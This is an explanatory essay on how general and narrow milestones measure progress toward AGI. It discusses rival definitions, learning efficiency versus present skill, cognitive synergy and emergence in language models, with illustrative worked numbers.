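# General and narrow milestones for measuring progress toward AGI

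## What general and narrow milestones are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. A milestone toward AGI is a result that someone proposes as a sign of progress toward it. Many milestones lie in a single domain, for example beating the world chess champion, scoring well on a test of language understanding, or proving a famous theorem. Researchers disagree about how much anyone can infer about AGI from such a result.

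One argument holds that scores in a single domain mislead in both directions. A score measures how well a system performs when it is tested. Engineers can build or train a system to score high in one domain, and it may still be unable to do or learn anything else. A system that learns quickly in every domain may score low in all of them because it has had little experience or because its builders have not finished it. If both happen often, a score is weak evidence of how close AGI is, whether it is high or low. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016) put forward an early version of this argument. They wrote that researchers mostly evaluate AI by performance on a specialised task, which suits narrow systems but not general-purpose ones, because general-purpose systems have to cope with tasks their designers never foresaw and so have to learn and change over time. One reply is that systems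 that do well in one domain may usually do well in others, in which case a single score is evidence about the rest.

The dispute resumed in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics step by step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. Elon Musk took the proof as evidence that superintelligence had arrived, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that AI still could not drive a car without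 any human help, even though developers have billions of hours of driving data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Musk was judging AI by its skill in one domain, while LeCun was considering how much experience a learner needs. One reader objected to LeCun that the teenager had 17 years of training before the first lesson, and another that driverless cars already carry customers.

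### Rival definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and that people could use in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. That book described AGI partly by a system's ability to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains that the name caught on among computer scientists who thought projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field to single tasks.

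Later definitions have a different emphasis. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of a recent Anthropic model, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. It describes the model as "almost" there, with gaps in important areas.

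Definitions of AGI differ so much that the same system can be AGI under one and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes this as a long-standing problem. Two decades ago, a survey had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, their critics largely agreed about what the model did but disputed whether that counted as AGI. Commercial interest makes the problem worse. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions come from companies that sell the models, and that each company's definition becomes entangled with its own product's features. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's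 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

A milestone is therefore incomplete until its author states which definition of AGI it measures progress toward. For example, a system that could do most paid office work but learned nothing new while doing it would be a large step toward AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, but a much smaller one toward AGI as Goertzel's book described it.

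### Breadth and learning

A domain benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks from one field, such as programming or language understanding. It measures skill, which is how well a system performs in that domain when tested. Learning efficiency is instead how much skill a system gains in a new domain per unit of experience, given what it already knew. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence in roughly this way. LeCun's comparison is weakest in how it treats prior knowledge, because twenty hours of driving practice is a small amount of experience only if one leaves out everything a teenager has already learned about roads, objects and other people.

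A specialised system is built or trained for a single domain and has little ability to acquire skill in others. A general learner is good at acquiring skill in many domains, whatever its current skill level.

People who call a test "narrow" or "general" often conflate two distinctions, whether it covers one domain or many and whether it measures present skill or the ability to acquire skill. Together, these distinctions give four kinds of test. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts definitions of AGI in a similar way, by whether the AI can already do tasks or can learn to do them, and by the scope of those tasks, from anything at all down to the important things that humans can do.

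| | Present skill | Ability to acquire skill |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | A chess rating | Improvement with play in one new game, such as Pokémon for a system that has never met it |
| Many domains | Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic subjects | ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games that come without instructions |

The lower left cell causes most of the confusion. An AI system can do well on an exam in many subjects because its training data covered them all, but developers still treat such exams as general. They usually test language models on batteries of benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that people take the results as evidence for or against general intelligence. Mitchell criticizes the bar exam and other tests designed for people because they cannot distinguish an AI that regurgitates training data from one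 that learns flexibly. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do many things the exam doesn't test, but nobody can assume the same of a machine with the same score.

Tests of learning also have a weakness, because they require a task that is new to the system. Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI tests, described an AI agent playing Pokémon as a good example of an agent exploring a world, but added that the underlying model had already taken in a great deal of Pokémon material during training. For that model, the game was partly a test of skill and belonged partly in the left-hand column. Conversely, chess is the usual example of a test of skill, but a tester who compares a program's rating after ten games with its rating after a thousand is measuring improvement. The column a test belongs in depends on what the tester records and what the system has already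 seen.

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions based on learning, partly because these have an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, whereas a definition based on performance needs more and more benchmarks. I think this overstates the difference.

 Somebody still has to choose the new tasks, and the choice is as open for learning as it is for performance.

### Task-based and generalisation-based AI

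In 2020, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, drew a related distinction between two ways of building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task it will perform. In the generalisation-based approach, a system generalises from earlier experience, so it can handle new tasks with little or no task-specific training.

Ngo compares the task-based approach to the way people harnessed electricity. Electricity is a powerful and general technology, but engineers still had to design a device for each use. Similarly, a computer can process almost any input, but somebody has to write detailed instructions for each piece of software. He considered the game-playing systems of the time task-based, since they performed well only at games such as Go or StarCraft in which they had a lot of experience. His first example of the other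 approach was GPT-2, an early language model. Its developers trained it to predict the next word in a body of text, and it then achieved the best results of its day on several other language tasks without further training on them. His second example is humans, because evolution and childhood prepare people for adult jobs mostly through tasks that look nothing like those jobs.

He treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because the boundary of a "task" is arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, later faced human opponents with different styles. Playing them could count as the same task or as a small generalisation.

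Ngo expected the task-based approach to work well wherever developers can gather plenty of data. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and thought it might automate most of the work even in medicine, law and mathematics. He doubted that it would reach jobs such as running a company, because the relevant facts could concern anything in the world and there are too few chief executives to learn from. If he is right, tasks with little available training data are better for telling the two approaches apart than benchmarks in data-rich domains, where both approaches can lead to a high score.

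The distinction also helps to explain why breadth and learning are often treated as the same thing. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo gave Filan several ways to think about general intelligence: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over weeks or months. He thinks they are connected because each makes it harder for a system to rely on memorised rules of thumb, which can be enough in a narrow domain. That is a reason to expect breadth and learning efficiency to go together in practice, but they are still different measurements, because a developer with enough data can add breadth one domain at a time.

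### What people use milestones for

People use milestones to estimate how close AGI is, steer research, and decide when to take precautions. The same result can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

Burnell and colleagues focus mainly on estimation. They write that without a clear way to measure progress, people underestimate or overhype current tools, and policymakers struggle to design effective rules. Narrow milestones can suddenly upset such estimates. One week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Forecasters who had tied AGI to that proof must now either expect AGI sooner or decide that the proof was a worse indicator than they had thought.

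Milestones can serve as targets that steer research. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2011) proposed seven scenarios as milestones on a roadmap, hoping that separate research groups would coordinate around them. They took their overall goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who wanted "educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special-purpose system for each job. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who worked in AI when the term AGI was spreading, defended narrow targets too. She told Scientific American that many supposedly narrow goals, including game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence. A target can therefore be useful to research even when reaching it is poor evidence of generality.

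Milestones that trigger precautions have to give warning early enough for people to act. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030, so it favours safety measures that a developer could put in place quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign. He argues that, even if the system that proved it is not yet general, its methods should extend to anything whose results one can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has made a huge quantity of partly enriched uranium. The weak point in his argument is that the extension to other fields is a prediction, since the proof shows only what the methods did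 in mathematics. But even a narrow result that shows little about generality can justify precautions if the skill is dangerous in itself or speeds up the development of more capable systems.

### False passes and missed progress

A false pass occurs when a system meets a milestone without the general progress its author had in mind. If someone had set winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as a milestone toward AGI, IBM's Watson would have produced a false pass in 2011, when it beat two of the show's champions. The show's questions range over many subjects, but Adams and colleagues point out that moving Watson's technology to healthcare or call centres would have required significant reprogramming and people to score the relevant data.

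Missed progress is general progress that a milestone does not detect because the score is still low. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. A milestone that required expert performance in any one field would have shown no progress when those models appeared. This example assumes that the models were general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google believes they were, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first.

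Neither error is visible in the score. Adams and colleagues could identify Watson's limits only by asking what it would take to adapt the system to other work, and that question remains open for the Riemann proof. The question is also harder to answer there because Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right starting point before it outpaced him, so the milestone belongs to both of them.

The harm each error does depends on how the milestone is used. A false pass can draw research money toward specialised systems or lead to safety measures before anyone needs them. Missed progress can lead a funder to abandon a promising general learner, or leave a government or developer without safety measures when a capable system arrives. Someone who uses a milestone as a warning may reasonably accept many false passes to avoid one case of missed progress, but someone announcing that AGI has arrived doesn't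 have that reason to accept them.

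## Why a fast learner can score low at first

The claim that domain scores mislead in both directions rests on three premises.

1. A system's generality lies in its ability to acquire skill, whatever skills it has at the moment.
2. A general learner gets its skill in each domain from experience there, so its score starts low.
3. Engineers can raise a specialised system's score in one domain without improving its ability to acquire skill in others.

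If a general learner starts low, its builders can make progress while its score in a domain stays poor, and a milestone based on that score won't reflect the progress. A false pass is also possible if engineers can raise the score by specialising, because the system can then reach the milestone without becoming more general. How often either error occurs depends on other facts, above all whether scores in different domains rise together.

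The premise about generality is closer to a definition than to a finding. Someone who accepts the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter could reject the premise, because that definition concerns only what a system can do. Even *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016), which defines intelligence as the ability to acquire skills, says that once a system has a skill, the time it took to find it no longer matters. That is true for a customer who wants the work done, but not for a forecaster who wants to know what the system will be able to do in a field nobody has trained it for.

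The usual argument for the premise uses humans as its example. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, points out that the world's eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design can work out how without anyone redesigning the brain first.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose there are ten domains, each scored from 0 to 100. A specialised system scores 80 in one of them and 0 in the other nine, and further experience changes nothing. A general learner starts at 0 everywhere, and after n hours of experience in a domain it scores

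95(1 − e^(−n/100))

where e is a constant of about 2.718. The learner's score approaches 95 but never reaches it. The 100 in the formula is the time constant, which sets the speed of learning: every 100 hours of experience closes about 63% of the remaining gap to 95.

| Hours in each domain | Learner's score in each domain | Specialised system's score in its own domain | Learner's average over ten domains | Specialised system's average over ten domains |
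|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 17 | 80 | 17 | 8 |
| 100 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 8 |
| 185 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| 200 | 82 | 80 | 82 | 8 |

The learner's average score across all ten domains matches the specialised system's after about nine hours in each domain, but the learner needs about 185 hours to match it in the specialised system's own domain. Between those two points, a tester who looks only at that domain will rank the specialised system higher, even though the learner has the higher average.

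The result depends partly on the learner's ceiling of 95. If the ceiling were 75, the learner would never catch up with the specialised system in that one domain, although it would still be far ahead on average. The learner would then never meet a milestone that required a score of 80.

So far the learner has started each domain from scratch. Rosa and Feyereisl argue that accumulated skills speed up the acquisition of new ones. In their example, getting to an airport is hopeless as a newborn's first task but feasible for a child who has learned to crawl, walk and open doors. They put no figure on the effect, so suppose that each domain the learner masters cuts the time constant for the next one by 20%. It then needs 185 hours to reach 80 in the first domain, 148 in the second, 76 in the fifth and 25 in the tenth. All ten take about 824 hours, instead of 1,846 without the speed-up. After 20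 hours in its tenth domain the learner scores 74, compared with 17 after the same time in its first.

The first domain is therefore the worst guide to what this learner can do, and it is the one an impatient tester will see. The 20% saving could not continue forever, because the learner could then master any number of further domains within a total of about 923 hours, which is absurd. Real domains share only some of their demands, so the savings must shrink at some point.

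### Skill and the rate at which it grows

In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) expresses the same contrast using S(t), a system's problem-solving ability at time t, and S′(t), the rate at which that ability is changing. He calls S(t) skill or expertise, and thinks S′(t) is closer to what people mean by intelligence. An ordinary program that returns to the same state after every run has a constant S(t), so its S′(t) is zero however high its score. In most machine learning, S(t) rises during training and then levels off. Wang reserves the word "adaptation" for systems that keep improving at a roughly steady rate throughout their lives.

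The learner in the example fits two of these descriptions. Within a single domain, it behaves like an ordinary machine-learning system, gaining almost a point an hour at the start but only about an eighth of a point an hour after 200 hours. If it moves to a new domain every 200 hours, its total score across domains rises by about 82 points each time, which is close to Wang's adaptation. A tester who measured improvement only in a domain the learner had nearly mastered would conclude that it had almost stopped learning.

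Wang also explains why people trust a single score. Humans start life with fairly similar abilities, so the more skilled of two people the same age has probably learned faster. Computers have no common starting point. A program may score 80 because it learned quickly or because a programmer wrote the answer into it, and nobody can work out S′(t) from the score without knowing where the system began. He points out that the intelligence quotient was a kind of rate, since psychologists divided a child's "mental age" by their actual age.

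This is good support for the premise that engineers can raise a score without raising the ability to learn, but weaker support for the claim that general learners start low, because Wang's scheme allows a fast learner to start anywhere. The scheme is also a sketch, since he assumes that someone has a reasonable way to measure S(t) and reports no measurements. He places NARS, a reasoning system he works on, in the adaptive category because of its design, not a test. He recommends that testers measure how much a score increases over a period, which he calls dynamic testing. But he warns that even a dynamic test has to use particular problems, and that whoever selects them biases the result.

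### Child machines and educable systems

Researchers thought about how to judge an untrained learner from the beginning of the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered how to program a machine to play the imitation game, in which a computer has to pass for a person in conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away.

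Turing wanted a faster way to build a thinking machine, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. He hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program, and assumed that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child.

Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another to see whether it was better or worse. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

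Turing proposed the child machine because it would save programming labour. He never argued that low scores mislead people about progress, but his procedure assumes something similar, since an experimenter who judged each child machine by its conversation on the first day would have no reason to prefer one to another. He also left open how much to build into the machine. He wrote that one could keep it as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logical inference. A machine with that system would do well at logic from the start, so a learner's first scores depend partly on what its designer chooses to build in.

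Proudfoot (2017) traces the idea of the child machine into modern robotics, where the main ambition is to build a machine that can point, smile and recognise its carer's face as an infant does. A robot that could do all of this would be a remarkable achievement but would score zero on an exam written for adults.

Nilsson's "educable systems" belong to the same tradition. He was already worried about specialisation in *Eye on the Prize* (1995), where he described how AI had moved from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", each competent in one small area, and predicted a move back. In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he put Turing's child program under the heading of educating educable programs. He also listed the field's work on game playing, theorem proving, speech recognition and expert judgment, and asked, without answering,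 whether some combination of these skills would add up to human-level AI. Another slide charts AI's progress by human age, with a 40-year-old diagnostician in 1970, a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, and a 10-year-old child at a date marked only with question marks.

Nilsson's own measure of progress, however, counts a skill only once it reaches an acceptable level. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his 2005 "employment test", which measures progress toward human-level AI as the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Suppose each domain in the worked example is a job and 80 is an acceptable score. After 100 hours in each domain, the learner scores 60 everywhere and qualifies for no jobs, while the specialised system qualifies for one. By 185 hours, the learner qualifies for all ten. An educable system could therefore score zero on Nilsson's test until shortly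 before it passed.

Foresight Institute notes that some of the jobs on Nilsson's list take years of training and that the average person can start others immediately, so the fraction would probably rise in steps rather than all at once. In 1995, Nilsson also predicted that general programs would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. This weakens the premise that a fast learner starts with low scores, because a general system that could pick up a chess program and run it would play superb chess on its first day.

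### Three ways to start weak

Saying that a general learner "starts weak" can mean that its training has only just begun, that it is an early prototype of a new kind of system, or that it has encountered an unfamiliar domain. Byrnes makes all three claims in the same essay about what he calls brain-like AGI, a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet and that would learn roughly the way the human brain does. He expects it to replace large language models, which he thinks will never become AGI.

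Byrnes compares training a brain-like AGI to training the board-game program AlphaZero. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond. Language models gain powerful abilities quickly because they imitate human text, but Byrnes thinks existing human knowledge naturally limits what they can gain from imitation. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, which he guesses would take a couple of weeks. This supports the premise that a general learner gets its skill from experience, but in a rather trivial way, because any system that learns, general or not, is poor before training.

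His claim about prototypes is much bolder. He predicts that brain-like systems will stay little known and far less impressive than the language models of 2025 until at most two years before superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He argues that any obstacle that could keep such a system from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from doing useful intellectual work. Once developers had overcome those obstacles, he thinks, they might need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He says developers in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, spend millions of person-years on the same stage.

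Unlike a novice, who scores low for lack of experience, a prototype scores low because it lacks working parts, and more practice won't supply them. The premise that skill comes from experience therefore doesn't support Byrnes's prediction. He also needs the premise that a general system achieves little until most of its parts work together. If that is true, tests can still miss progress, and even a tester who waited and measured improvement would see none.

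Byrnes imagines asking a superintelligence about cryptocurrency when nothing in its training had mentioned the subject. It might not know the answer, but after a day of reading and experimenting it would understand the subject more deeply than any human expert. He also gives the example of a person who sits down at the controls of a new kind of remote-operated robot and gets rapidly better within a few hours. He concludes that a system might fail to understand something during a safety test and figure it out afterwards.

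The worked example represents this case, which supports the argument because the learner is fully trained, is weak in only one domain, and already has the ability to acquire skill when it scores low. A tester can easily check this by retesting the learner the next day.

Byrnes guesses that the weakness would last a couple of weeks in training and a day in an unfamiliar subject. He doesn't estimate how long it would last in prototypes, only that there would be at most two years between a system that seems irrelevant and superintelligence. These are all guesses about systems that don't exist, but the differences matter to anyone who relies on milestones for warning. A score that is misleading for a day does little harm, while one that is misleading until the last two years before superintelligence could be disastrous. None of the three cases affects the premise about specialised systems, which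 is based on Wang's point about computers and on examples such as Watson.

### Objections

Developers train a system before they test it, so weakness at the start of training almost never affects a public milestone. But training cannot fix a prototype that doesn't work, and it cannot prepare a system for a domain that its developers didn't foresee or have no data for.

The objection does mean that fewer domains are unfamiliar, though. Developers train large language models on text from nearly every field that people write about, so the models have relevant experience for most exams. GPT-2 set records on language tasks that it had never trained on, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that a general learner starts low. Rosa and Feyereisl's point about accumulated skill is also hard to reconcile with that premise, because a learner that knows nine domains will probably start the tenth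 with some useful knowledge. A safer premise would be that a learner starts lower the less its earlier experience has to do with the domain. Under that premise, an exam in law or programming is unlikely to miss progress in language models because they lack experience, but it could easily miss progress in a robot that has learned only by handling objects.

Sceptics can also object that new methods have usually produced a strong result in some domain early on. GPT-2 did so years before language models could do most office work. If that pattern continues, anyone who watches enough domains will get some warning, even if most of a new system's scores are poor.

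Byrnes concedes that when a technology could make a lot of money, people rarely make a sudden breakthrough that they could have made many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Most of these are good ideas that people overlooked for a long time, so they don't support his prediction about prototypes, which requires that an idea can look poor for years while capable people are working on it.

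Two considerations weaken the objection. First, the historical record is biased. Researchers and funders tend to abandon methods that produce no early success, so nobody knows how many of those methods would have worked with another ten years of effort. Second, the early success may come where few people are looking. Byrnes allows that companies might make money from an early version of brain-like AI in robotics while the rest of the world ignores it. Someone whose only milestones are exams and mathematical proofs would probably miss that sign. In that case, Byrnes and the sceptics disagree more about whether anyone will recognise an early sign than about whether there will be one.

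The most damaging objection to excusing low scores this way is that people could excuse any failure with the same argument. If a research programme has produced nothing for twenty years, its supporters can always say that their system is a general learner at an early stage.

The three premises do not justify that reply, because they imply only that a low score doesn't rule out generality, not that it is evidence of generality. Suppose that one in every 100 new research systems is a general learner, that the learner scores low at first, and that 90 of the other 99 also score low. The chance that a low-scoring system is a general learner is then one in 91, barely higher than the one in 100 before the test, and the system is still very probably a failure.

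To be credible, supporters of a low-scoring system have to predict its later scores in advance. In the worked example, the learner scores 17 after 20 hours, and a poor system that can never get above 20 might score the same. Later tests would distinguish them, because the learner reaches 31 after 40 hours and 60 after 100. If supporters predicted a score near 60 after 100 hours and the system gets 19, they were wrong about it. Turing's procedure could expose a failure similarly, since the experimenter teaches each child machine and compares it with the next.

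A prototype that doesn't yet work can't be tested this way, because it has no learning curve to predict. Its supporters can point only to the design, or to parts that work on their own. This makes the excuse for a low score hardest to check in the case where Byrnes expects low scores to be most dangerous. He does make one prediction that could soon be proved wrong, which is that language models will never be able to carry out projects such as founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If one of them did, he would lose his main reason for expecting a different kind of AI to take over. If none did, that would support his doubts about language models, but it would not show that any particular low-scoring prototype was on the way to AGI.

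## Why a half-built general system can score low on every test

A prototype may score low because it is missing parts that more training won't supply. Goertzel and Wigmore gave a reason to expect this in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), written while they were working on OpenCog, a design for human-level AGI that combines several kinds of memory, each with its own learning process. They noticed that AGI researchers broadly accepted some tests for a finished system, such as earning a degree in the same way as a human student, but that nobody could say how to tell whether a system was 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way there. Goertzel had raised the problem in *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), and he still considered measures of partial progress "controversial and problematic" in a survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014).

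### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel and Wigmore begin by observing that a small change in how a complex system is built can greatly change what it does. They call a property "tricky" if it is this sensitive to how the system is built, and they suspect that general intelligence is tricky whenever computing power is limited. Their main reason is cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level AGI depends on several components working together. Goertzel later described this synergy, in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), as processes helping each other when they get stuck.

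Their example is a system that needs ten critical components. It has human-level intelligence with all ten, is dramatically impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They admit this is a simplification. Nobody has drawn up such a list, and a different design might need seven components. They think the same could happen in a system that has no separate parts, only quantities that vary continuously.

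Cognitive synergy alone doesn't explain why specialised systems would do better, because a badly impaired general system could still be the best one available. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore add a stronger hypothesis, tricky cognitive synergy, which holds that for any given task, some system much simpler than any six of the ten components does the task much better than those six. This could be true if components that must cooperate are harder to build, or necessarily more complicated, than components that work alone. In their experience with OpenCog, fitting a process tightly to the others usually took more work than preparing a similar one for use on its own.

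If they are right, a specialised system will beat a half-built general system on any test, so comparing the two may be badly misleading. They conclude that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. Two-thirds of an AGI may be as little use as two-thirds of a human brain, so weak results may not mean that the developers are on the wrong path. They acknowledge that they have proved nothing, but deny that they want an excuse to avoid tests and say they would love a rigorous one to show sceptics and funders.

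Goertzel and Wigmore do not quantify the collapse in performance. For illustration, suppose that every task uses all ten components, that each missing component multiplies performance by 0.3, and that a simple specialised system scores 50% on its own task. The table also shows what happens if each missing component reduces performance by less.

| Components in place | Score if each missing one multiplies performance by 0.3 | Score if by 0.7 | Score if by 0.9 |
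|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| 8 | 9% | 49% | 81% |
| 7 | 2.7% | 34% | 73% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 24% | 66% |

With a multiplier of 0.3, the general system loses to the specialised one even when only one component is missing. Developers who go from six components to eight have done half the remaining work but gained only about eight percentage points, while the tenth component adds 70. With a multiplier of 0.9, a system with six components beats the specialised one. A six-component system loses only if each missing component reduces performance by more than about 16%. Goertzel and Wigmore give no evidence about the size of this reduction.

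### Four practical tests

Goertzel and Wigmore list four examples of tests that might show partial progress:

- The coffee test: go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee, which includes finding the coffee and learning what the machine's buttons do.
- Story understanding: read or watch a story, then answer questions about it at various levels of abstraction.
- The elementary school reading curriculum, which includes picture books as well as plain text.
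- An arbitrary video game: learn to play it from experience, with or without written instructions.

The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he predicted in a 2007 PC World interview that no robot would ever be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

For each of these tests, some AGI researchers believe that only a system well on the way to human-level AGI could pass, while others expect that a specialised system could too. They disagree because they have different theories of what general intelligence requires. The only way to find out is for many people to spend a long time trying to pass the test with specialised methods. A single success would prove that a specialised system can pass, but years of failure might mean only that nobody had found the right method.

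When a reader suggested the Hutter Prize, a text compression contest, Goertzel replied that people could make moderate progress on it by tuning existing compression programs. He thought dramatic progress would be extremely hard, and that there might be no feasible progress in between.

### Replies to the argument

Russell Wallace argued on an AGI mailing list that generality makes progress hard to measure, because a system that does very well on one test may be unable to do anything else. He recommended a compound test of many different tasks. Goertzel answered that the ranking would then depend on how much weight each task received. He also thought a collection of specialised programs would do at least as well as a general system until the general system was rather advanced.

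Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, wanted to see a system's learning history. If someone claimed to have a robot that could pass the coffee test, he would be interested only if the same robot had learned a series of skills up to and including making coffee. He called this a gut feeling he could not make rigorous. Goertzel objected that a developer could program in the final skill and have the system reveal it step by step. But anyone allowed to inspect the program could expose that trick. Elsewhere in the discussion, Goertzel accepted that developers who have confidence in their approach can measure progress within it. He considered it hard to measure progress only by what the system accomplishes, without knowledge of its internals or faith in the theory behind it.

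He did suggest one such measure, which was to give systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watch them learn. This would stop developers from preparing a specialised program for each task or staging a display of learning. But he predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on it until they reached a critical level of internal completeness, after which their capabilities would jump and then improve steadily. If he was right, the measure would miss most of the progress made before the jump.

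### Evidence for and against a collapse

Cognitive synergy is hard to refute because Goertzel and Wigmore don't name the components or say how many there are. If a system fails, its developers can always say it needs another component. Goertzel's predicted jump is easier to check, but he gives no date for it and doesn't define the critical level.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) provides some support from a small, artificial experiment with diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. A task that combines several basic abilities requires all of them at once. If a model has probability p of learning each ability at each step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has learned all n of them by time t is

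(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If a skill requires ten abilities, a model with a 50% chance of having learned each one has a 0.1% chance of having learned them all. At 90% for each, the chance is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. The combined skill therefore seems to appear suddenly, and the curve resembled the experiment's results. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) derives a related result for a simplified kind of neural network, in which a single fact that links others can suddenly make many new inferences possible.

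But the basic abilities improve before the combined skill appears, and a tester who measured them separately would see the progress. A half-built system will score low on every test only if every test needs a component it lacks.

Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, described a similar difficulty in a comment on the post. Planning requires many processes, so when a patient plans badly it is hard to tell which one is damaged, and his field needs simpler tasks that isolate each one. He added that these are probably the tasks specialised AI systems solve most easily. A test of one component can therefore detect partial progress but is easy to game, while a test of all the components together is harder to game but may detect nothing until the system is almost finished.

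Large language models are the main evidence against a sharp threshold, though they seemed at first to support one. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that many abilities were missing in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), arithmetic from a few examples appeared at about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the abilities were scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores jump while finer measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text, improve smoothly. For example, a model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right only about once in a thousand attempts. The dispute continues,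 and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other studies have questioned how generally the smooth pattern holds.

Even if some of the jumps are real, they came at different model sizes for different tasks. Wei's team also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that many abilities arise smoothly. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) also predicts gradual progress, with a tenfold increase in scale taking a model from single skills to pairs of skills, and another tenfold increase taking it to groups of four. These patterns don't resemble a system that can do almost nothing until its last few components are in place.

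GPT-5 also scored 100% in mathematics and in reading and writing despite scoring zero for storing long-term memories, an ability that many people consider essential. These figures appear in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), which uses scores for ten cognitive abilities, with 100% representing a well-educated adult. Multiplying the scores together instead of averaging them lowers GPT-5's overall score from 58% to 16%. This drop comes from the formula and does not show that poor memory damaged the model's mathematics.

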